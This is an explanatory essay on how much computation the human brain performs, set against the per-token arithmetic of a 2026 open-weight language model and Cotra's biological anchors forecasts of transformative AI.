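Most of these models are of rodent cells, and human neurons may be more capable. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* compares models of human and rat cells from layers 2 and 3 of the cortex. The dendrites of the human cell could produce about 25 separate NMDA surges at once, compared with 14 for the rat cell.

Some human dendrites also respond to either of two inputs but not to both together. Computer scientists call this operation XOR, and a unit that only adds up its inputs and applies a threshold can't perform it. In these dendrites, weak stimulation produces the largest response and stronger stimulation dampens it.

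These findings are evidence against the integrate-and-fire theory, but weaker evidence for a higher FLOP/s estimate. If the computation required grew in proportion to the number of independent surges, going from 14 to 25 would less than double it. A few artificial units can compute an XOR. Raising the estimate from 10^18 to 10^21 would require about a thousand times more computation per neuron than the ceiling allows, and nothing yet found in human dendrites comes close to that.

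### Arguments for 10^20 or 10^21

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders estimate the brain's computing power at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s. They start with the range Cotra uses, 10^15 to 10^16, and make two corrections.

First, they multiply by about 1,000 because real neurons are more complex than artificial ones, relying partly on Beniaguev and colleagues. They also point out that a synapse contains hundreds of proteins, drawn from about two thousand that vary between synapses, and argue that this machinery would be unnecessary if a synapse were a single number. Second, they multiply by about 100 because a neuron computes whenever it "decides" whether to fire, not only when it fires. They write that counting only spikes is like estimating a file's size by counting only its 1s.

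The protein argument is weak. Because a synapse is made of short-lived molecules, it could need all that machinery to keep its strength steady for years and change it at the right moments, yet still pass on something close to a single number. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also misdescribe the neuron study. They say that the network had hundreds of thousands of parameters and predicted recordings from a neuron in a dish, but it had 9.2 million and predicted the output of a computer model of a neuron.

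More importantly, the smaller networks make most of the first correction unnecessary. If an accurate model needs four times as many parameters as an integrate-and-fire neuron, the factor of 1,000 falls to about four. With the factor of 100 unchanged, their method would give 4 × 10^17 to 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

The factor of 100 is also doubtful. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are right that a neuron's voltage keeps changing between spikes, but a mixed program that updates only the neurons on a clock already accounts for that.

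They give an 80 percent chance that human-level AI will need an amount of computing power within a factor of 10,000 of their brain figure, in either direction, but they don't claim that it needs as much as the brain does. They note that a call centre worker's brain has to keep her sense of smell and her reflexes running during a call, while an AI doing the same job could leave them out.

Tim Dettmers reached his figure of about 10^21 in 2015 in a similar way. He compared a neuron to a small convolutional network, the type then common in image recognition, because a neuron's dendrites and synapses transform signals in several stages before the cell body combines them. The comparison was reasonable, and the studies of single neurons have since given it some support. But anyone using it has to guess the size of the equivalent network, and estimates for one well-studied neuron have since differed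 by a factor of more than 1,000.

### A limit from the brain's energy use

Carlsmith also looks for a ceiling that doesn't depend on knowing how neurons work. He uses Landauer's principle, which puts the minimum energy for erasing a bit at about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most

20 watts ÷ (3 × 10^-21 joules per bit) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits per second.

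If a computer needs at most one FLOP per bit the brain erases, 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain.

That last step is the weak one. In principle, a physical system can compute without erasing anything, by keeping enough information to run every step backwards. If the brain did much of its work that way, the limit wouldn't hold. A computer might also need many FLOP for each bit the brain erases, if there is no efficient way to translate what the brain does into ordinary arithmetic. Carlsmith doesn't think the method is conclusive, but some of the experts he consulted were quite confident in arguments of this kind. He gives less than a 10 percent chance that matching the brain takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s.

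The same arithmetic can be used to check the high estimates. At one erased bit per operation, 10^21 operations a second would use 3 watts, which is less than the brain uses. Thagard's 10^23 would use 300 watts, and the 10^25 of level 6 would use 30,000. Both are more than the brain uses, so it can't be performing that many irreversible operations. This limit applies to matching the brain's abilities, but simulating its molecules might still take that many operations.

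The brain also uses far more energy than this limit requires in the one case for which Merkle estimated its energy use. He calculated that moving a nerve impulse along one millimetre of fibre takes 5 × 10^-15 joules, more than a million times Landauer's minimum. If most of the brain's useful steps take that much energy, it performs far fewer than 7 × 10^21 of them a second. So the energy argument makes figures above 10^22 hard to defend, but it gives no basis for choosing between 10^18 and 10^21.

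### Noise, redundancy and the fruit fly

The brain works reliably even though its parts are noisy. When a spike reaches a synapse, the chance that a given site releases its chemical signal can be below 10 percent or above 90 percent. In one large simulation that Carlsmith cites, changing one spike among millions reorganised the whole network's activity within half a second. Random events in a living brain shift spikes constantly, yet thought doesn't break down, so it would be strange if behaviour depended on details finer than this noise.

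The argument is strongest against the molecular levels. A synapse can contain so few molecules of a given kind that chance fluctuations dominate a reaction that would be stable in a larger volume. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that a model may need only the statistics of such reactions.

Noise is less of a problem for the claim that dendrites compute, because an NMDA surge involves many channels and can be reliable even if the individual channels are not. Noise limits how precisely a model must calculate, but that doesn't mean the model can replace a nonlinear response with a sum. In 2018, Ujfalussy and colleagues more directly tested whether it can, using a detailed model of another pyramidal cell receiving realistic inputs. Carlsmith reports that adding up the inputs and then applying a single nonlinear step predicted the voltage with more than 90 percent accuracy.

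Researchers have mapped nearly all the connections in an adult fruit fly's brain. In a whole-brain model published in 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues took the wiring from this map and gave every neuron the same simple integrate-and-fire rule. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons respond to taste and which ones the fly needs to start feeding.

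The model did this without dendrites or internal chemistry, which suggests that, for some behaviours, the wiring matters much more than the details of each cell. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had argued that brain simulation had a long way to go because researchers had a complete map of a worm's nervous system but had failed to make a simulated worm crawl or eat. The more recent worm models weaken that argument.

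However, feeding and grooming are fairly direct responses to a stimulus, and predicting which neurons take part is easier than predicting their exact activity. The fly model doesn't learn. Fly neurons are also much smaller than human pyramidal cells, so a point model of them may leave out less.

### Experiments that would help to settle it

One approach is to simulate the same small circuit at several levels of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom propose building the most detailed model possible, then simplifying it until its behaviour noticeably changes. This would show which of the included details matter, but not whether anything missing from the most detailed model matters too.

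Recordings from real neurons would avoid that problem. In a dish, researchers can already use light to activate individual synapses in a chosen order. Shaul Druckmann told Carlsmith that many nonlinear effects in dendrites are stronger when inputs arrive close together in place and time. If such clusters were rare in behaving animals, a simple sum of the inputs would usually be a good approximation, even if dendrites can do more in a dish.

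The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* recommends testing whole animals, starting with worms, young zebrafish and fruit flies. Researchers would record an animal's brain activity, then map the same animal's wiring and molecules. They could build one model with point neurons, another with compartments and a third with some chemistry, and compare how well each predicted activity and behaviour. A model with more adjustable parameters tends to fit the original recordings better even if its extra detail is irrelevant, so researchers should test whether each model can predict what happens when they switch particular neurons on or off.

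The main obstacle is that no method can yet record every spike from more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Even if point-neuron models performed better in the fly, someone would still have to repeat the comparison in a mammal's cortex, where the large pyramidal cells are.

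## What today's AI systems show about the lower figure

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, test the lower figure more directly than estimates based on the brain's parts do. They now do many intellectual tasks that used to require a person, and when a developer publishes a model's design, anyone can calculate how many operations it performs. If one copy does a task as well as a person while running at less than 10^15 FLOP/s, then 10^15 FLOP/s is enough for that task, regardless of how neurons work.

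### The arithmetic behind one token

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. What it has learned is stored in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. To process a token, the model multiplies each parameter it uses by an incoming signal and adds the result to a running total. That makes two operations per parameter, so

FLOP per token ≈ 2 × active parameters.

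"Active" matters because many recent models are mixtures of experts, which divide most of their parameters into blocks called experts and use only a few of them for each token. The unused experts take up memory but add no arithmetic. The number of chips sharing the work doesn't affect the operation count either. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) counts operations this way, leaving out small steps and the messages that pass between chips.

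The model must also relate each new token to the earlier text, a step called attention. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, gives its extra cost per token as

4 × layers × attention heads × size of each head × tokens of earlier text.

Layers are the successive stages a token passes through, and heads are the parallel comparisons within a layer. The size of a head is how many numbers it compares for each earlier token. These comparisons take a negligible share of the computation for a short text but can take most of it for a long one.

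Multiplying the FLOP per token by the tokens per second gives the FLOP/s of one running copy. Most brain estimates have the same form, multiplying the number of parts by the updates per second and the operations per update. A model with 10^11 active parameters that generates 50 tokens a second performs 10^13 FLOP/s.

### One copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a good example because it is close to the best closed models and its parameters are public. Moonshot put them online in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active for each token, as reported by 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. The testing company Artificial Analysis measured its speed at 77.1 tokens per second in Artificial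 Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. One copy therefore performs about

2 × 1.04 × 10^11 × 77.1 ≈ 1.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

That is about a sixtieth of 10^15 and less than a sixty-thousandth of 10^18. This figure depends on how fast the operator chooses to run the model. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, has the same number of active parameters but wrote 32.9 tokens a second in a test cited in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), which works out to 7 × 10^12 FLOP/s. Moonshot also sells a version of K3.1 Pro that runs two to three times as fast. If that version has the same number of active parameters, it performs 3 × 10^13 to 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

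Long texts raise the figure more. According to the model description in Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, 24 of K3's 93 layers use attention that covers all the earlier text. The other 69 use a form that takes less computation and keeps a running summary of fixed size. The description does not give the size of each head, so the table uses an assumed size of 512, the effective size Erdil gives for DeepSeek-V3, which has a similar kind of attention.

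| Earlier text | FLOP per token | FLOP/s at 77.1 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Very little | 2.1 × 10^11 | 1.6 × 10^13 |
| 10,000 tokens | 2.6 × 10^11 | 2.0 × 10^13 |
| 100,000 tokens | 6.8 × 10^11 | 5.2 × 10^13 |
| About a million tokens, the maximum | 5.2 × 10^12 | 4.0 × 10^14 |

These are probably overestimates for K3.1 Pro, because Moonshot replaced some of the model's full-attention layers with sparse ones that use only part of the earlier text.

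A model also does arithmetic on the text it reads. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Stateful Inference-Time Search* (2025) applies the same rule of two FLOP per parameter to every token, read or written. This matters for agents, models that work through a task on their own using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. An agent might read ten new tokens of files and test results for each one it writes, which would bring its average to about 1.8 × 10^14 FLOP/s at short lengths. Only new tokens count because the agent can save its results for earlier text instead of processing that text again at every step.

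So one copy usually stays below 10^15 FLOP/s, often far below. An agent could exceed 10^15 if it kept reading ten tokens for each one it wrote, with a million tokens already in its context, but few tasks are like that.

### What a copy can do at that speed

K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability when it came out on 23 October 2026. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 each scored 53. K3.1 Pro also completed 65.7 percent of the tasks on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of realistic command-line programming work.

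Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes a longer piece of work. The model built a simulator of human walking on top of an anatomical model with 402 muscle components, then, over 167 separate assignments, improved the program that controlled the muscles. When its changes to the scoring rule failed to improve how the arms moved, it ran experiments on the simulator to find out why instead of adjusting the rule again. Choosing a useful experiment is part of what people mean by research ability, though this is one case, picked by the company that sells the model.

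Other results are weaker. In Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026), the older model took nearly an hour per task to produce work such as spreadsheets and presentations from large collections of files. It met 51 percent of the marking criteria, and the best model tested met 56 percent. K3.1 Pro also came only 13th on Agent Arena, a ranking based on more than 17,500 sessions in which real users gave it long tasks.

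AI systems also solved well-known open problems in mathematics during 2026. That is better evidence of high-level reasoning than any of these scores, but the companies behind the most famous proofs don't publish their models' active parameter counts, so outsiders can't do the same calculation for them.

### Long runs and large teams

A long run increases the total number of operations, not the number per second. If Kimi K3 wrote without pause for an hour, it would perform about 2.5 × 10^16 FLOP in writing, which a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s would finish in 25 seconds. K3.1 Pro wrote 150 million tokens in all the tests that make up the index, or about 3 × 10^19 FLOP. The same machine would need just under nine hours for that. (Both totals leave out reading and the extra cost of attention.)

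A model's speed is a poor guide to how much computation it uses for an answer. K3.1 Pro used 150 million tokens, compared with a median of 87 million for similar models. A model that performs fewer operations per second might take longer, so a fair comparison with a person has to set a time limit, as Carlsmith does when he asks for working code within an hour.

Teams are different, because copies running at once do add up.

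| Copies of K3.1 Pro writing at the same time | Combined FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 × 10^13 |
| 62 | 10^15 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 × 10^16 |
| 62,000 | 10^18 |

If a thousand copies of an AI system solve a problem together, that doesn't show that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough to solve it at the same speed. But it would also be unfair to compare their combined computation with that of one person working for the same few days, since hard problems take people years. A thousand copies running for ten days would perform about 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP, which a brain credited with 10^15 FLOP/s would perform in about two years of full-time work.

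A commenter on *Counting AGIs*, an online essay about how many human-level AIs could run at first, thinks the first AI to transform society will need every available way of using more computing power. One way might be to run millions of copies as a swarm, in which case no single copy would be transformative. A million copies of K3.1 Pro would perform 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP/s, sixteen times the upper figure. On this view, the computing power one copy uses is a poor guide to how much the most important abilities require.

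### Why the chips are rated so much higher

The hardware that runs K3.1 Pro can do far more arithmetic than one copy uses. The usual bottleneck in writing text is memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch numbers from its memory. To write a token, the chips must fetch every active parameter. Kimi's parameters take up about half a byte each, so writing 77.1 tokens a second for a single user means fetching

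1.04 × 10^11 × 0.5 bytes × 77.1 ≈ 4 × 10^12 bytes per second.

Fergus Finn's *Inference Arithmetic* gives the example of hardware that can fetch 6.7 × 10^12 bytes and perform about 4 × 10^15 FLOP every second. One copy of K3.1 Pro at this speed would use 60 percent of the hardware's bandwidth but only 0.4 percent of its arithmetic capacity.

Operators recover much of the waste by serving many users together, so that they can use each parameter they fetch for several people. In Finn's example, the hardware has to process about 295 tokens at once before arithmetic becomes the limit. Reading a prompt easily passes that threshold, because the model can process all the prompt's tokens in parallel. A mixture of experts makes sharing harder, because different users' tokens go to different experts. By Erdil's formula, a batch of only 100 tokens would use more than 80 percent of K3's experts.

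Adding chips doesn't remove the problem, because passing messages between them takes time. Erdil found that this delay limits the speed of models spread over many chips more than memory bandwidth does. He estimated that GPT-4 could write at most 56 tokens a second on 173 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and that using more chips would slow it down. Training uses the hardware more efficiently because it can process huge batches of text at once. Large training runs reach 40 to 70 percent of the chips' peak arithmetic speed, according to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026).

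The model also has to fit in memory. K3.1 Pro takes up about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed, so it needs at least 18 H100s to hold it. Each H100 is rated at about 10^15 FLOP/s, so 18 of them have a combined rating of about 1.8 × 10^16 FLOP/s. The RTX 4090, the gaming card from 2022, could in principle do the arithmetic for five copies of the model, but its 24 gigabytes of memory would hold less than 2 percent of one copy.

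So a single chip rated at 10^15 FLOP/s would not be enough for this kind of intelligence. This doesn't contradict Carlsmith's estimate, which assumes enough memory and a fast enough connection to it, but it means the 10^15 figure alone can't determine which computer to buy.

### How much of the claim this tests

The evidence that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough for many intellectual tasks now looks strong, and each copy of a program often seems to need well under that. This evidence depends only on whether the program does the task, so it avoids the main weakness of Drexler's comparisons, which require a guess about what share of the brain does the same job as the program.

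We learn much less from these results about the brain itself. K3.1 Pro would write the same code at the same speed whether the brain performs the equivalent of 10^13 FLOP/s or 10^21. We can count the model's operations directly, but Shiller points out that any figure for the brain requires some translation, since brains don't do arithmetic on floating point numbers and work on very different principles even from artificial neural networks.

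Some people nonetheless see the progress of language models as support for the brain estimates. In the forum thread *Is it a coincidence that GPT-3 requires roughly the same*, one reply calls it "not super surprising" that human-like abilities should appear around human levels of computing power. But if the brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s, K3.1 Pro runs well below that level. One might argue that a language model should be compared only with the parts of the brain that handle language. If those make up a tenth of the brain, they account for 10^14 FLOP/s. K3.1 Pro would still use only about a sixth of that when writing from a short prompt, and about half with 100,000 tokens of earlier text.

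But Carlsmith's claim covers the brain's tasks in general, and brains do much that language models don't. *Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles* (2025) accepts that language models match or exceed people at some language tasks, but looks for features of natural intelligence that AI has yet to capture, particularly for machines that act in the physical world. The walking simulator illustrates this gap, since its simulated person could walk for only 11.2 seconds after all 167 assignments.

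Seeing in real time could take a lot of computing power if a system simply passed every image through a large model. If a camera supplies ten images a second and each becomes 1,000 tokens, processing them all with K3.1 Pro's active parameters would take 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, twice the lower figure, not counting the computation needed to write any output. A sensible design would use a much smaller network for most of the images, and the image classifiers discussed earlier suggest that this could take little computation. But we won't know how small that network can be until such a system sees as well as a person does.

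A lack of computing power is probably not what keeps AI systems from learning continuously. K3.1 Pro's parameters stay fixed while it works, and Moonshot made it better than K3 by training it more. Learning from a token takes about three times as much computation as only processing it, so learning from everything the model wrote would take about 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s, well below 10^15. Learning something lasting from a handful of examples, as people do, is harder, and extra speed won't make that possible unless someone finds a method that can use it.

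In the discussion of *Counting AGIs*, Byrnes says that he and the essay are "talking about different things" because he doesn't expect human-level AI to be a language model. Another commenter thinks early versions will probably consist of several language models inside a larger system that learns from feedback. Most of the computing would then still happen in the language models, so arithmetic like that for K3.1 Pro would remain a fair guide. If Byrnes is right, the missing abilities will come from a different kind of program, and we can't use language models to estimate how much computing it would need.

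K3.1 Pro's failures are not evidence that 10^15 FLOP/s is too low, because one copy usually runs at a small fraction of that speed and may fail for lack of better software. In Coefficient Giving's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith qualifies his claim with the words "given the right software, which may be very hard to create". A program's failure at a task therefore doesn't refute the claim, since a better program might succeed, but one program that does the task within 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to confirm the claim for that task.

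## How a brain-parity figure is chosen for AI comparisons

Forecasters had to choose a figure for the brain's computing power long before anyone could count the operations of a language model that writes working code. Moravec chose 10^14 instructions per second, and in 1998 he expected cheap computers to reach it in the 2020s. Kurzweil chose 10^16 and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by the early 2020s.

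Moravec's hardware forecast held up well. The RTX 4090, which went on sale in 2022 for about $1,600, performs about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s. On the same measure, Kurzweil's forecast was too optimistic by a factor of nearly 200. Both men extrapolated a steady fall in the price of computing, so most of the difference between their forecasts comes from their brain figures, which differ by a factor of 100.

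### When the machines got there

Supercomputers reached these speeds years before home computers did, so we can check what AI could do at the time.

| Speed in FLOP/s | First supercomputer to reach it | AI at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | Blue Gene/L, 2005 | A driverless car finished a 132-mile desert course |
| 10^15 | Roadrunner, 2008 | The breakthrough of deep networks in image recognition was still four years away |
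| 10^16 | K computer, 2011 | IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* |
| 10^18 | Frontier, 2022 | ChatGPT came out six months later |

In 2008 Roadrunner had the speed that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough to match the human brain, but nobody had a program that could use that speed to think. The last row doesn't support the 10^18 figure, because ChatGPT didn't run on Frontier and one copy of a language model needs only a tiny fraction of Frontier's speed.

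Sandberg and Bostrom forecast how much computing power $1 million would buy. On their slow trend, for ordinary computers, it would buy 10^15 FLOP/s in 2023 and 10^18 in 2042. On their fast trend, for supercomputers, it would reach those levels in 2008 and 2019. In 2023 an H100 cost roughly $30,000 and performed about 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, so $1 million bought about 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s. That was about thirty times the slow trend's forecast for 2023 and about a thirtieth of the fast trend's forecast for 2019.

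The result depends on the numerical precision used. With 32-bit numbers, an H100 performs about 6.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s, so the same money bought 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, close to the slow trend. With 4-bit numbers, each accelerator in Nvidia's 2026 Vera Rubin line has a peak rating of about 5 × 10^16 FLOP/s, according to Sachin Sharma's *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*. At $50,000 each, twenty of them would reach 10^18 FLOP/s for $1 million, sixteen years ahead of the slow trend. Brain estimates rarely specify a precision, so we can't use them to choose between these dates.

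Counting consumer graphics cards could also have changed the earlier date. Sandberg and Bostrom mention a disputed price of $0.20 per billion FLOP/s for such cards. At that price, 10^15 FLOP/s would have cost $200,000 in 2008, whereas Roadrunner, the machine they cite next to their 2008 date, cost around $100 million.

### From running a brain to training one

An estimate of when hardware will match the brain's computing power leaves out the computation needed to train an AI system. Carlsmith noted in his report for Open Philanthropy that a forecast that includes training also accounts for some of the difficulty of developing the software.

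In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) used Carlsmith's work to forecast when a developer could afford to train a single model capable of being transformative AI (TAI). TAI is AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

Ajeya Cotra starts with 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain and multiplies by ten because she expects AI models to use computation less efficiently than the brain does. The result is 10^16 FLOP per "subjective second", the time a model takes to process as much information as a person does in one second. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that for a language model, this is the time it takes to process three or four words. A faster model goes through more subjective seconds in each real second.

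Next she estimates the number of parameters. Neural networks typically perform 1 to 100 operations per parameter each time they process an input, and she expects a model working at human speed to process 0.1 to 10 inputs a second. From these ranges she chooses about 30 operations per parameter per second, which gives 3 × 10^14 parameters, similar to the number of synapses in a brain.

A larger model needs more training examples. Cotra assumes that the number of examples grows a little more slowly than the number of parameters, roughly as its 0.8 power. She must also decide how much experience each example contains, which she calls the effective horizon length. It measures how long the model must act before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. Predicting the next word gives an answer almost at once, while running a company might take years. The cost of training is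 then

training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per example × number of examples.

With examples of about 32 subjective seconds, her median is 10^31 FLOP. Working backwards, that implies about 3 × 10^13 examples.

Because she is so unsure about the horizon, she uses three versions of this calculation. She adds three other biology-based estimates of the computation needed for training and gives each of the six "anchors" a weight.

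| Anchor | Main assumption | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about a thousand times the computation of a brain growing up, before a later upward adjustment | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Examples last about 32 subjective seconds | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | The model has as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10^8, and its examples last years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
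| Medium horizon | Examples last about nine subjective hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Examples last about a subjective year | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much computation as all nervous systems performed from the first neurons to humans | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10 percent covers the possibility that training would take even more than evolution did. All these figures assume the algorithms of 2020.

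Cotra turned her estimates into dates by assuming that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, until it reached 1 percent of the largest economy's output. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) gives her results as a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

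Going from the brain to an AI model is one of the weaker steps in the estimate. Cotra compared engineered devices with natural ones, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. In a comment that Alexander reprinted in *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph pointed out that most of these comparisons have little to do with machine learning in 2020. They would have given nearly the same penalty twenty years earlier or later, although the algorithms of 2000 were far worse. We can't use a penalty that ignores the quality of the algorithms to estimate how much computation a model built with them would need.

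### A lifetime of brain activity and a training run

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to compare with real systems. A person takes about 32 years, or 10^9 seconds, to grow from a baby into a highly productive adult. If the brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s, that comes to

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP.

Developers passed this figure some time ago. Google's PaLM, a language model from 2022, took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A run forty times as large would take 10^26 FLOP. Whether either run uses more computation than a human brain does in a lifetime depends on which estimate of the brain's FLOP/s is used.

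| Brain figure in FLOP/s | One lifetime in FLOP | PaLM, in lifetimes | A 10^26 FLOP run, in lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 2.5 | 100 |
| 10^16 | 10^25 | 0.25 | 10 |
| 10^18 | 10^27 | 0.0025 | 0.1 |

A large training run uses far more computation than a person's education and upbringing if the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, but less if it performs 10^18. We might conclude from the higher figure that AI developers have found a more efficient way to learn than the brain has, and from the lower figure that they haven't.

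Cotra didn't expect the lifetime figure of 10^24 FLOP to be enough. Models already needed much more experience than people do. She estimated that GPT-3's training text amounted to about 100 lifetimes of reading, and that AlphaStar practiced the video game StarCraft for 10,000 lifetimes. Evolution may also give babies useful expectations about faces or the way objects move. She therefore multiplied the lifetime figure by about a thousand, a factor she called somewhat arbitrary.

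She also made an economic argument against the lifetime anchor, which moved her median from 10^27 to 10^28. If training a transformative model cost as little as that anchor implied, companies could already have afforded it, and investors must have badly undervalued AI. The argument looks weaker now, because companies went on to spend far more on training. In 2020 they may not have known what more spending would achieve.

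After allowing for better algorithms, a run of 10^26 FLOP in 2026 would fall between the medians of Cotra's lifetime and short-horizon anchors, which she gave only a quarter of the total weight together. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds that progress in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, is on the order of several times a year. If each operation became three times as useful every year, the run would be equivalent to about 7 × 10^28 FLOP in 2020. At six times a year, it would be equivalent to about 5 × 10^30 FLOP.

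### Yudkowsky's objection

In a 2021 essay subtitled "The Trick That Never Works", Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected using biological quantities to predict when AI will arrive. The brain runs on about 20 watts, he argued, but nobody would expect AI to arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and computers turn energy into thought in such different ways. He thinks computation is also a poor guide, because the amount needed depends on the method, and the method that first produces human-level AI may not exist yet.

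In 2022, Alexander explained the objection by imagining a Victorian scientist who wants to know when people will travel through space. The moon already travels through space, so the scientist extrapolates the growth of ocean liners to estimate when a ship will be as large as the moon.

Defenders of Cotra's report replied that Yudkowsky was attacking assumptions she hadn't made. She treats one huge model trained by familiar methods as a brute-force option, and doesn't say that AI must resemble a brain or even that such a model is the most likely route to it. If someone finds a better method, AI will arrive sooner, so Epoch AI calls her answer a "soft upper bound."

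That reply defends the method but makes its median date less informative. If people are looking for better methods, we should expect them to succeed before the brute-force date, and Yudkowsky expected AI much earlier than 2052. Cotra partly agreed. She thought her model probably underestimated the chance of AI arriving by the later dates, since researchers would have found other routes by then, and overestimated the chance of it arriving by the earliest ones, because of unforeseen obstacles.

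Evidence since 2020 supports each side on a different point. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander argues that the kind of shift he understood Yudkowsky to predict has not occurred, and that models have improved fairly predictably as developers used more computation. Cotra was right to measure computation. But Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting AI well before the 2050s also look sound, although deep learning produced it without a new paradigm.

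The brain figure itself has worked less well as a threshold. Kimi K3.1 Pro performs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token when the text is short. If a subjective second is three or four words, or about five tokens, the model uses 10^12 FLOP per subjective second, a ten-thousandth of what Cotra expected a transformative model to need. A mouse has about 0.1 percent as many synapses as a person, so if the human brain counts as 10^15 FLOP/s, a mouse's brain also comes to 10^12. Anyone in 2020 who used brain parity to predict the abilities of a model like K3.1 Pro would have expected it to be about as clever as a mouse, yet it can write software. Still, it may not be the transformative model that Cotra had in mind, and later models may be much larger.

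### Which inputs went wrong

In his 2026 review, Alexander looks for the error that put Cotra's median in the 2050s. He relies on a 2025 analysis by John Crox, who compared the assumptions in her model and in Tom Davidson's updated model with data from Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective computation, the amount available adjusted for better algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold a year.

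They were fairly close on spending and on the price of computation. Their largest error was on algorithmic efficiency, which they expected to improve by about 30 percent a year but which improved by about 200 percent. Cotra had relied mainly on one study, by Hernandez and Brown, of how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. That amount fell 44-fold in seven years, which means efficiency rose by about 70 percent a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative models because she thought it would be easier to improve on a narrow test than on everything such a model must do.

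Later research suggested the opposite. According to Alexander, algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks, where plenty of good ideas remain, than on easy ones. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on her estimate of algorithmic progress than on any other input. The blogger Nostalgebraist had mentioned, almost in passing, that the estimate rested on a single paper about image classifiers.

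Crox moved the date for human-level AI in Davidson's model from 2043 to 2030 by using the newer growth rates, without needing to change the brain figure. Alexander also found that Cotra's result barely changes if we keep only the anchor that combines a human-sized brain with horizons of hours to days.

A thousandfold error in the brain figure would have mattered less than one might expect. If Cotra had started from 10^18 FLOP/s instead of 10^15, her model would have a thousand times as many parameters and would need about 250 times as many examples, because 1,000^0.8 is about 250. Under the horizon anchors, training would then take 250,000 times as much compute. Developers would make up the difference in about ten years at 3.6-fold growth a year, and in about five at 10.7-fold. The error in algorithmic efficiency alone would reach the same size after fifteen years, with efficiency growing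 threefold a year instead of 1.3-fold.

These delays assume that growth continues, and would be much longer if spending or chip production hit a limit. Five years is also a large error for anyone who expects AI within a few years. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised the model for using single values for how fast algorithms improve and prices fall. A range for each would have shown much more uncertainty about the date, including a greater chance of very early AI.

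### Counting brains in the world's chips

Some writers use a brain figure to estimate how many human minds the world's AI chips could match, instead of to predict a date. A tenfold change in the figure then changes the count tenfold. A reasonable estimate puts the world's AI chips at the equivalent of about 40 million H100s at the end of 2026. At 10^15 FLOP/s each, they have a combined peak of 4 × 10^22 FLOP/s.

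| What counts as one brain | Brain equivalents in the world's AI chips |
|---|---|
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 40 million |
| 10^16 FLOP/s | 4 million |
| 10^18 FLOP/s | 40,000 |
| An emulation that occupies 10,000 to 40,000 H100s | 1,000 to 4,000 |

Depending on the row, the chips match as many brains as there are people in a large country, a large city or a town. A FLOP/s figure alone is a poor guide to emulation, as the last row shows. A thousand H100s could in theory supply 10^18 FLOP/s, but an emulation would need many more just to hold its synapses in memory.

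None of these numbers measures how many AI workers the chips could run. Dividing the same total by the 1.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s that one copy of K3.1 Pro uses gives 2.5 billion copies, but limited memory capacity and speed would make the real number far lower.

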